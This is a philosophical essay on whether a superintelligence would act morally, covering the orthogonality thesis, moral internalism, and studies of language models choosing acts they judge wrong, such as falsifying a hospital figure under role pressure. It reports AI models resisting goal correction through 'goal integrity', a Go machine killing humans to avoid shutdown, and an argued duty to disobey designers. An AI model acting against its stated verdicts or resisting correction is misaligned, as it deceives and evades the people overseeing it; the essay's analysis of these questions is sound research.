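Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, denies that we can count on a superintelligence to do what it knows is right. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent has for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would need to know about tides and sieves, but it could learn about them without acquiring another final goal.

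Many philosophers think that rationality involves more than this skill. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be very good at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

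The thesis has a few exceptions. A machine that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. For other goals, Armstrong argues, a critic has to claim that no highly capable machine could have some particular goal, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one because a powerful being had threatened to destroy it if it failed. It is hard to believe that making paperclips is such a goal.

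Armstrong's argument is about which machines could exist, but people who worry about superintelligence also want to know which ones are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes his wording for inviting confusion between the claim that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible and the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motives. Someone could accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible and still think nearly every superintelligence people might actually build would care about morality.

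The Humean theory of motivation would make the orthogonality thesis easy to defend. If belief never motivates without a desire, a machine could acquire every true moral belief and remain as keen on paperclips as before. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, for any of these reasons:

- The machine might have some other desire strong enough to override the motivation that came from its moral beliefs.
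- High intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. Fully understanding moral facts might take some faculty that a superb planner could lack.
- The machine might work so differently from us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, found it hard to imagine a machine with nothing that worked like a belief or a desire, because it is so unclear what would count as one. The other two possibilities matter more, because each would make a different step in the main argument against Bostrom fail.

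### The argument that it would act well

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true for a superintelligence to be moral just because it was intelligent. He had already used moral realism to probe Bostrom's view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The argument runs:

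1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act in accordance with them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine will act morally, whatever goal its designers gave it.

Häggström calls the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts they are all true, but accepts that if they are, we should expect the paperclip maximizer to give up its goal. He labels the second premise "cognitivism", though it claims much more than that moral judgments are beliefs. His "internalism" is also much stronger than the motivational kind, since it requires the agent to *act* on what it knows. It is close to the view Mackie attributed to Plato.

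Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, restates the argument with ordinary motivational internalism and notes that its premises are fairly popular. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and 41 percent favoured internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

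Without the first premise, the machine would have no moral facts to discover. It might still make moral judgments, and on the internalist's view they would motivate it, but its intelligence would give us no reason to expect them to resemble ours. Realism may not be the only basis for expecting a resemblance, however. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent, just by being an agent, is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of all others. If that argument worked, a superintelligence could reach a moral conclusion by thinking about its own position as an agent. But the argument would show only what the machine was committed to, and the machine might not care about being consistent.

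The second premise is more plausible if moral truths resemble mathematical ones. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay by a moral realist, argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. These facts aren't located anywhere in the physical world, so if the machine can learn them, it should be able to learn moral facts too. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes the same comparison but concludes only that humans and machines would have a decent chance of agreeing, because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question.

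This caution seems justified. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can find the mistake by going through it line by line. Smith's imaginary philosophers Shinger and Shcanlon have done the equivalent in ethics and still disagree, and it is not clear that being cleverer would help them. A machine that learned ethics from human beings might also start from unreliable data. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave us our moral convictions because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and the convictions could have done that whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad discuss what these arguments mean for AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. The realist essay answers that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to correct some of our instincts. This is a fair reply if pure reasoning can reach moral truths, but a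 weaker one if we can only test our moral theories against convictions that evolution gave us.

### How a real motive can lose

If a superintelligence does know what is right, though, and simple internalism is true, it must have at least some motivation to do it, but this may not be enough to make it act well. Suppose a machine runs a paperclip company and always chooses the plan with the most points. It gives a plan 1 point for every million paperclips. Because it sincerely judges that it ought not to kill, it also takes off 50 points for every person the plan would kill. It has to decide where to build a factory.

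| Plan | Paperclips (millions) | Deaths | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the hill | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Flood the valley and build there | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 − 50 = 950 |

The machine floods the valley. Its moral motive is real, since it would have built on the hill if flooding the valley had yielded only 40 million more paperclips. But flooding the valley yields 100 million more, which is worth twice as much to the machine as the life of the person who drowns. It chooses the deadly plan whenever the extra output is more than 50 million paperclips per death.

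Greater intelligence could make this machine worse. Suppose it discovers a plan that would produce 10,000 million more paperclips than the best harmless one. It will now accept up to 199 deaths, although it condemns killing as much as it did before. It might instead discover better harmless plans. To be sure that the machine never killed for paperclips, we would need a penalty larger than any possible gain, or a rule that excluded deadly plans before it counted any points. Simple internalism implies neither, and because it allows for weakness of will, it also allows for this machine.

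Conditional internalism gives even less assurance because, as Dung points out, a superintelligence might not meet the condition. It is hard to say what "psychologically normal" would mean for a machine, and a machine that plans flawlessly could still be practically irrational in Smith's sense.

The realist essay denies that a desire for paperclips could keep controlling a fully rational mind in this way. It argues that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them, and that a machine that experienced pleasure would realize that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. It also argues that engineers can't simply write an overriding desire into a machine, because they shape its motives indirectly, by training. But an unintended desire can be just as strong as an intended one. And when people overcome disgust, they usually have other motives for doing so, such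 as sympathy for those who disgust them. The paperclip company's machine has one such motive, but it is too weak to overcome the desire for paperclips.

Sekatskaya, who takes seriously the idea that a machine might come to share objective moral values, also distinguishes recognizing an obligation from being forced to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and we blame them for doing so because they could have obeyed. If a superintelligence were a moral agent in this sense, it too could knowingly do wrong.

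### Dung's reply

Dung raises a more basic objection. He assumes for the sake of argument that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could know them, and that an unrestricted form of internalism is true. He still denies that these assumptions rule out a superintelligence with terrible goals, for the following reasons:

1. Internalism is a claim about the concept of a moral judgment. It tells us when we are entitled to say that someone has made one, and doesn't predict what effects moral judgments will have.
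2. Internalists can therefore accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give excellent advice but have no motivation to behave morally. They will say that he doesn't sincerely judge that he ought to. Perhaps he uses moral words in inverted commas, as Hare suggested, or isn't really competent with them, as Bromwich argues.
3. He fails to make moral judgments because the states behind his words don't motivate him. A lack of intelligence has nothing to do with it.
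4. The same can be true of a machine. If it announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

"This is not comforting," Dung adds. Internalism changes how we should describe the machine, but not what it can do. No bachelor can be married, but a bachelor can still marry, and he then stops being a bachelor. Similarly, even if moral judgments always motivate whoever makes them, a machine can still be unmoved, in which case it makes no moral judgments.

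This is a good reply to the conceptual claim that most internalists have defended, but it is less effective against philosophers such as Nagel and McDowell. On their view, if a machine came to believe that it ought to do something, the motive would follow, and the machine would have changed. Dung would have to say that the machine might never form the belief. An internalist of either kind can then ask how something so intelligent could fail to see what it ought to do.

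### What would the unmoved machine not know?

Knowing that killing is wrong requires believing that it is. So if Dung's machine has never judged killing to be wrong, it doesn't know that killing is wrong, however well it writes about ethics. If realism is true, the machine has failed to learn a fact. A defender of Häggström's argument can therefore say that Dung's machine has a large gap in its knowledge and so would not be superintelligent.

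If this machine is far better than us at engineering, strategy and persuasion, it can turn us into paperclips whether or not we call it "superintelligent". The important question is whether its moral ignorance would make it worse at anything else.

It is hard to find an example in which knowing what is right would lead a superintelligence to do it. Suppose the machine wants to buy a town's land and has to guess which offers the residents will find insulting. It needs to know what makes people feel cheated, but it doesn't need to agree that cheating them would be wrong. In Smith's example, a blind woman sorts objects by colour using touch. She may not fully understand what red is, but she puts every object in the right pile. The machine could likewise classify acts as right or wrong the way people do, and predict everything that follows from people classifying them that way.

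A defender might say that people judge new moral cases partly by how they feel about them, as Overton suggested when he doubted whether we would ask the depressed widow for moral advice. A machine without such feelings might repeat familiar verdicts but misjudge new cases. That could well happen, but the machine could find out what people would feel by asking them or building a good model of them. Some realists also hold that moral facts help explain events, for example that people revolt because their society is unjust. A machine that couldn't recognize injustice might then fail to foresee a revolt. But it could predict the revolt from the hunger, the rigged courts and the anger.

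So a machine that is morally ignorant in this way seems to lose very little that it would need for its plans, though it can't see that its own goal isn't worth pursuing. Bostrom doesn't count that as a failure of intelligence, but some of his critics do.

### Could it reconsider its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people expect a superintelligence to escape human control because it would have more of the *general* intelligence that human beings have. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Human beings can also reflect on their goals. For example, a woman brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether there was any point in it.

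Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear superintelligence suppose that it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Their view seems to imply that it could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason for this limit, since a machine flexible enough to find out about power stations should also be flexible enough to question the goal of winning.

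Häggström replies that the machine could think about all of these things. Suppose someone gets the paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Since it would make fewer paperclips if it changed its goal, it would keep the goal it has. Theorists call this tendency *goal integrity*. Dung likewise explains that the machine is able to revise its final goal but has no motive to.

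There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's stories, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its final goal for the sake of the old one.

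The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never really been making paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal of that kind, and the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that it can't. Goal integrity explains why a mind that cared only about paperclips would continue to do so, but not whether a mind with general intelligence could care only about paperclips in the first place.

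Human beings are the only generally intelligent creatures we know of, and they do revise their goals. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise, but this is not very convincing because people have starved themselves to death for political causes. His better answer is based on reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does, and the system learns to increase its score. The same methods work for almost any rule. Some programs have even learned to collect points in a video game by skilfully moving in circles forever, which serves no purpose. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training on almost any reward function could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

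The realist essay supports Müller and Cannon with an analogy. It argues that expecting a machine to reason well about everything except what is worth doing is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on whether a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

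Aaronson's remark is reasonable, but the analogy leaves out how mistakes are discovered. A machine with false beliefs about black holes will make false predictions about the stars, so its trainers can correct it, or it can correct itself from its own observations. Wanting paperclips need not lead to any false predictions. A machine that becomes more intelligent by correcting its mistakes could therefore lose every false belief about black holes and still want paperclips.

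Müller and Cannon briefly consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They say that anyone who relies on this possibility must defend it, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a machine with no *moral* motivation may have plenty of other motivation, as the paperclip maximizer does. They are right that the possibility needs a defence, though much of the literature on amoralists is an attempt to give one.

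### Does learning about morality bring concern with it?

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect intelligent machines to be moral. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and to what is ethically relevant may have the same source. If so, sensitivity to ethics could be "a deep feature" of machines with high general intelligence, and removing it would damage their other abilities.

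Railton describes the evidence in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). Children develop morally as they learn about causes and about other people's minds. Animals navigate using two maps, one centred on themselves and one that isn't drawn from any point of view, and infants seem to do something similar with people. They track how an adult treats them and also whether she is competent and helpful towards others, and they use this to decide whom to learn from. Railton calls such representations "quasi-moral" because they are impartial and concern features like reliability and cooperativeness. He expects machines that have to deal with people and with one another to do better if they form such representations too.

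He is probably right that a machine needs this information. But a confidence trickster also needs to know who is trusting, who is generous, and who keeps promises, so that he can choose his victims. An impartial map of other people's interests would be useful for almost any goal.

Railton could answer that children seem to acquire concern along with the information. Young children act on the difference between moral and conventional rules. If a substitute teacher tells them to jab a pencil into the next child before speaking, they refuse, though nobody rewards them for it, and explain that it would hurt. But the children may have sympathy as well as understanding, and an externalist will say that the sympathy stops them. To support Railton's suggestion, we would need evidence that people who lack the concern also lack the general abilities. Psychopaths are the obvious people to study, but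 even their moral reasoning seems to differ little from other people's.

Dung also points out that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's argument concerns what is likely to happen when machines learn among people, and a paperclip maximizer could exist even if he is right. But an estimate of what is likely is more useful to designers than a proof that such a machine is possible. The orthogonality thesis suggests that a machine reflecting on its goal could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order that it could settle on only one. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a middle position, on which there might be a moderate number of goals the machine could settle on, some much better for us than others. Designers would then have to start the machine with a goal close to one of the good ones.

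Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence could keep its values separate from its thinking. There are too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to evaluate them all, so a mind needs values to direct its attention to what is relevant. Evolution gave living things such values. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without having to work out that it may be poisonous. Heylighen thinks language models pick up human values from human writing the same way they pick up knowledge.

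If Heylighen is right, no machine could calculate the effect of every action on the world's supply of paperclips, but a machine could still pursue paperclips with shortcuts. The animal's dislike of bitterness is a shortcut that serves its survival and reproduction, which are not moral goals, and Heylighen's own account of evolution shows how well shortcuts can serve such goals. His argument gives a reason to think that an intelligent mind must value many things, but not that it must value other people's welfare.

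### Which motive should designers supply?

If a superintelligence could know what is right without being moved enough to do it, its designers would have to give it a motive to act well. Externalism doesn't imply that they would fail. Most externalists think that good people already have such motives, and the orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that wants people to flourish, just as it allows for one that wants to make paperclips. Goal integrity would then help us, because the machine would resist losing its concern for us. Armstrong takes the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that they have to work at giving a machine good goals, since high intelligence won't guarantee them. Bostrom adds that a possible combination of goals and intelligence may still be hard to produce.

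*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without sentience could in principle have an effective desire to act justly. On some accounts of desire, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about, and a machine could have that disposition without having any experiences.

Internalists should want designers to do this work too. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine can be both generally intelligent and good only if it makes its own moral judgments. By Dung's reasoning, a simple internalist who agrees must also want designers to give the machine moral motivation, because without that motivation it won't be making moral judgments.

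Designers could try to supply either a de dicto desire to do whatever is right or a direct concern for people. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses a proposal of the first kind, called "moral rightness". The designers would give the machine the goal of doing what is morally right and leave it to work out what that is, since it would be better at this than they are.

One advantage of this is that the designers would not have to settle disputes in ethics or commit the machine to the opinions of their own time. Railton remarks that average moral opinion is very different from what it was two or three hundred years ago, and he hopes that artificial intelligence will correct some of our ethical views, as it may correct our views in medicine. If slaveholders had built a machine that cared directly about everyone they cared about, it might have ignored the people they enslaved, whereas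 a machine that wanted to do what was right could have discovered their mistake.

But such a machine would depend entirely on its moral conclusions. If there are no moral truths, it would have nothing to do. If there are some and it gets them wrong, it will act on its mistake with all its ability. Smith calls it a fetish to care only about doing right, and his complaint is a useful warning. A machine with no other motive would protect a child only while it believed that this was right, so one bad argument could make it stop. Huckleberry Finn believed that he ought to hand Jim over, but his feelings for Jim kept him from doing it.

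The machine might also be right, and few of us would welcome the results. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, were true. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are not hedonium, so it would kill us. According to the realist essay, if it really is objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed. Sekatskaya likewise says that a machine that found that its designers' values conflicted with objective morality would be morally obliged to disobey them.

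Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine would use almost the whole accessible universe to produce pleasure but leave us a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way. It would still have a hundred billion other galaxies to use. A machine that wanted only to do what was right would have no reason to accept the compromise if using our galaxy too were morally required. It is possible only if designers can give a machine some motive besides its moral knowledge, and if that knowledge doesn't overpower the motive.

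Direct concern for people would be less fragile. If a machine wanted particular people to be safe and free for their own sake, and then accepted an argument for killing them, it would still have a reason not to kill them. But the designers would have to specify that concern correctly, and people often fail to say exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, without considering that this would include his food. Heylighen retells a modern version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine meant to make people happy measures happiness by counting smiles, and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Goal integrity would make such a mistake very hard to correct. Even well-aimed concern wouldn't settle what the machine should do when it could help some people only by neglecting others.

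Railton's own proposal takes something from each approach. He would have machines keep to what the main moral theories agree on, so that nobody would have to wait for philosophers to find the one true theory and the machines' success would not depend on it. Engineers can similarly build a robot that learns about its surroundings by methods that work tolerably well on all the leading theories of evidence, even though statisticians disagree about which is correct. The machines would have a "moral core" that kept them responsive to morally relevant features of a situation however intelligent they became, and they would be able to go on learning and to criticize what people told them. Dale and Saad also try to avoid relying on a single theory, and favour what they call a parliamentary approach.

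Copp replied to Smith that the two motives can go together in human beings. A person's affections can also make her suspicious of arguments for doing something cruel. A designer who wanted a machine to have both motives would still have to decide how strong each should be, and which should override the other if the machine became convinced that it ought to do something terrible to the people it cared about. If its concern for them took priority, the machine would sometimes fail to act on a moral truth that everyone else had missed. But the people would still be there, and it could keep trying to persuade them.

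## Does a language model that ignores its own verdict refute internalism?

Existing language models sometimes choose acts that they class as wrong. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave several small models stories like this one. Dana works in a hospital's administration office and has to enter the average emergency room wait, which has been 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for waits under 30 minutes, and the bonus covers three jobs, including hers. When the prompt asked which option Dana should choose, the model OLMo-3 consistently favoured entering the true figure. When the prompt began "You are Dana" and asked for a choice, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

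An externalist might think that this is a real amoralist at last:

1. The model judges that it is wrong to enter 29 minutes.
2. It has no motivation to avoid entering 29 minutes.
3. So a moral judgment can occur without motivation, and simple internalism is false.

The case has some advantages over the human ones. Unlike Patrick, who is hypothetical, the model is real, and researchers can put it in the same situation thousands of times and examine its internal activity. But both premises are doubtful.

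### Does the model judge?

There are at least four ways to understand a model's answer that something is wrong. The table shows the kind of evidence that would favour each and what each would mean for the argument.

| Reading | What would favour it | If it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports what people call wrong | Its verdicts follow common opinion and never depart from it for reasons of the model's own | It has made no moral judgment that it could ignore |
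| It speaks for a character | Its verdicts change with the part it plays but are steady within each part | The character may judge, if anything does |
| It has beliefs in a functional sense | One underlying opinion predicts many different answers | It may be an amoralist |
| It has no attitudes at all | Its answers depend on the wording of the question and don't fit together | There is no one to be an amoralist |

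Hare's idea of an inverted-commas judgment seems to fit language models well, because they learned their moral vocabulary from other people's writing. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found some support for this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They gave 14 models pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Sometimes the phrase ended in "is morally" and sometimes only in "is". Many internal features that had seemed to detect moral content turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally".

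The parts of the models that produced the verdicts were less superficial. In each model, ten components had a large effect on the answer even when the prompt contained no moral word. Removing them reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by more than a third in 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, while removing ten components at random reduced it by at most 3 percent. The same components had as large an effect when the model assessed a rude remark or a risky shortcut as when it assessed a theft, which is close to what Sackris believes about people. The models still identified which standard was at stake, agreeing with human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time.

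So the models respond to what happens in a story, but someone who reports other people's opinions has to do that too. It would be more informative to ask a model both what it finds acceptable and what most people would find acceptable, as researchers have done with people high in psychopathy. If the two answers never differed, or differed only at random, the inverted-commas reading would look strong. If a model departed from common opinion, gave reasons, and applied the same reasons to new cases, it would be much harder to say that it was only reporting other people's opinions.

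The verdict may instead belong to a character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, teaches it many characters. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, contrast this with an older picture of the model as a role-player with no settled part. On the older picture, we can learn no more about a model's own opinions from its verdicts than we can learn about an actor's opinions from his lines. On the newer one, the verdicts belong to something more stable, the Assistant. The newer picture also fits a finding that training a model on one narrow task, writing insecure code, can bring out a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations.

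If the model speaks for characters, OLMo-3 may not have contradicted itself about the hospital. The question about Dana went to the Assistant, while the other prompt cast the model as a clerk who might lose her job. A model that predicts what such a clerk would do could enter 29 minutes for the same reason a novelist might have her do it. Researchers could test this by having the model make the choice as itself, with no human role, and checking whether it still falsifies the figure.

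Reblitz-Richardson also put the two questions to the model separately, so neither run had any record of the other. Beckmann and Butlin think that the model as it operates in a single conversation is one of the strongest candidates for a mind. If that is where the mind is, one individual gave the verdict and another entered the figure, so neither ignored its own verdict. This difficulty doesn't arise in other reports that Reblitz-Richardson cites, in which more advanced models acknowledged in their own reasoning that an act was an ethical violation and then went ahead with it.

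The externalist's argument works only if the model has something that amounts to believing that an act is wrong. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper on arguments that language models have no minds, defends a modest way of attributing beliefs to them. We say that animals believe and want things without assuming their beliefs and desires are just like ours, and we could speak of models the same way.

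Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this way of speaking helps predict what models do. In one task, models read patients' details and answered 16 questions for each patient about whether that patient had kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 percent of pairs of answers in the right order. Weaker models were much less coherent.

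None of their tasks was moral, but researchers could adapt the method by asking whether Dana would deserve blame for falsifying the figure, whether a friend should advise her to do it, and whether the hospital should apologise if she did. From the answers they could infer how firmly the model judges falsifying the figure to be wrong, then test whether this predicts what it does as Dana. If the inferred judgment predicted every other answer but not the choice, the model would have a coherent moral opinion that had no effect on its conduct, which is close to what Buckwalter and Turri call a thin belief.

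An internalist might reply that a model's choices are also evidence of what it believes. On one view that Smolin and Wilder discuss, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it has them and is rational. If a model regularly acted against its verdicts, we would then have some reason to doubt that it believed them. That reason would not be decisive, because we might predict the model's actions even better by assuming that it believes its verdicts but wants something else more.

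OLMo-3's verdicts were also rather unstable, since rewording the question changed the option it recommended in 30 percent of the scenarios. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios in which the verdict survived every rewording, the gap between verdict and choice did not shrink and, if anything, grew. Indecision is therefore a poor explanation of the gap, at least in those scenarios.

Sceptics may still deny that any belief is involved. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models merely simulate moral agency, without understanding or intentions, and proposes assessing them only by how they function. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the argument that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them by tracking how things are in the world. It replies that even if the words have meaning for this reason, it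 doesn't follow that the model means anything by them, and that there is no strong evidence that it does.

The usual tests of moral competence can't resolve this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that tested language models on ethics. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and fewer than half asked for a justification. A sincere judge, a skilled actor and an accurate reporter of public opinion could all do well on a test of verdicts. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found is better evidence, because a system that only reacted to the wording of each question would be unlikely to show it. This coherence makes the functional reading credible for the most capable models, and that reading is compatible with the beliefs belonging to the Assistant. The claim that a small model like OLMo-3 has moral beliefs is much weaker.

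### Can a machine intend what it isn't motivated to do?

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that a machine must do more than give verdicts to have an ethics of its own. It must work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to do what they require, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models do none of this. When one declines to help with a crime, it is conforming to constraints its designers imposed.

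Part of Lu's case against moral insight in language models is that they work by predicting the next word. But Lu also credits AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, with real insight into the game, although it simply picks the move most likely to win. By that standard, predicting words shouldn't rule out moral insight either. AlphaGo impressed people because professionals began to study and adopt its moves. Comparable evidence of moral insight would be a model arriving at moral principles that its designers hadn't supplied and that people found worth learning from.

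Lu denies that requiring the machine to *intend* to do right assumes internalism, relying on Michael Bratman's view that intentions are plans. A person can intend to keep a promise without much desire to keep it, and can feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help them. Similarly, an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral conclusions even if those conclusions did not by themselves motivate it.

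Lu is right that the requirement doesn't assume internalism, but the promise example doesn't show why. Internalists count any inclination to act as motivation, even one the person doesn't feel, so someone who firmly intends to keep a promise is already motivated in their sense. The requirement is neutral because it doesn't specify where the intention comes from. An externalist can attribute the machine's plan to its conclusion together with a standing desire to do right, while an internalist can attribute the plan to the conclusion alone.

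A machine could also reason its way to moral principles and form no intention to follow them. It would not have its own ethics by Lu's definition, which leaves open whether its conclusions would be moral judgments. Internalists and externalists would disagree about this machine just as they do about Patrick.

### Is the model unmoved?

Even if OLMo-3 judges it wrong to falsify the figure, its choice doesn't show that it had no motive to be honest, just as Ruth's keeping her money doesn't show that she had no motive to give. The model didn't enter 29 minutes in 12 of the 32 runs, and it may have had some motive not to in the other 20 as well.

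In the scenarios where the pressure had some effect, OLMo-3 gave the forbidden option an average probability of 0.44 when acting, compared with 0.26 when judging. Many of these scenarios offered three options, and an indifferent chooser would give each about a third, which is less than the model gave the forbidden one. The remaining 0.56 therefore can't be treated as the strength of its better motives. Better evidence of a restraining motive comes from 38 other scenarios, out of 208, where the model hardly ever took the forbidden option despite the pressure.

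Even there, the motive need not have been a moral one, since the model might just prefer cautious-sounding answers. *Artificial Persons* suggests a way to find out. It distinguishes between acting *from* a principle and merely acting in accordance with it, and proposes that the difference is how robust the behaviour is. Someone who acts from a principle keeps to it when it stops being convenient. Researchers can vary a model's circumstances in ways they could never vary a person's, and they may eventually be able to see from its internal activity whether the principle helps produce the behaviour.

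In a small experiment of this kind, OLMo-3 and Meta's model Llama-3.1 took the forbidden option less often when they had to reason about the stakes before acting than when they first did a non-moral task of the same length. An internalist could point out that the original verdict was about what *Dana* should do, while internalists hold only that people are moved by judging what they themselves ought to do. Perhaps the model made that judgment about itself only when it had room to reason, and not when it had to answer immediately with a single letter. Smolin and Wilder also found that the beliefs they attributed to models changed as the models reasoned.

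But Reblitz-Richardson then tried cases in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule rather than protecting that person. The effect of reasoning on Llama-3.1 was about a seventh as large as before. So the motive that reasoning strengthens in OLMo-3 may be to follow stated rules, which matches doing right only when the rules are good. Internalism requires a motive that follows the model's own moral verdict, even when the verdict is that the rule should be broken.

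### Knowing and acting inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model's verdicts influence its choices, so researchers have also looked at its internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven models before and after post-training. They looked for patterns of activity corresponding to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven models had a distinct pattern for each concern after pretraining alone. Post-training sharpened some of these distinctions and blurred others, but it didn't create them.

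When the researchers artificially strengthened one of the patterns, the model's answers to a questionnaire about moral values also shifted, nearly always towards the corresponding concern. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against "moral mimicry", in which a model copies moral language without any stable organization behind it. It is good evidence that the organization exists. But answering a questionnaire is still giving verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that the patterns affect what a model does when it could gain by doing wrong.

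Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied something closer to action, namely how models decide whether to refuse a request. In OLMo-3, the representation of moral matters was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training reoriented it once without rebuilding it. But the mechanism behind refusals formed mostly during post-training.

This mechanism made little use of what the model had already learned about morality. Using matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the moral representation carried about two thirds of the relevant effect on OLMo-3's moral verdicts but only about a quarter of the effect on its refusals. The part of the representation that refusals did use was mostly a narrow signal that something harmful was going on. Similarly, an official who denies any form containing the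 word "explosives" may understand a good deal about right and wrong without using that understanding to decide.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the test used only 42 pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1, by contrast, refusals drew on the wider moral representation about as much as verdicts did. The results for Qwen2.5 were unclear. OpenAI's GPT-OSS seemed to rely on the signal of harm, but the evidence was only a correlation.

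The two sets of results don't support the idea that models act against their verdicts because the mechanism that produces their actions has no access to the moral representation. Llama-3.1's refusals draw broadly on moral content, yet Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 are the two models that clearly acted against their own verdicts under pressure. GPT-OSS's refusals seem to depend on a narrow signal, yet it showed no detectable gap between verdict and action when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. Refusing a user's request and choosing what to do as Dana may depend on different mechanisms.

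### How much this helps the externalist

These experiments still offer externalists some encouragement, especially in one comparison. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each post-trained the same pretrained Llama-3.1 model. Under pressure, Meta's model acted against its verdicts, while the test detected no gap between verdict and action in Ai2's. Whatever the two models learned about right and wrong in pretraining was the same, so it alone could not have determined whether they acted on it. Roskies draws a similar conclusion about people from patients with brain injuries.

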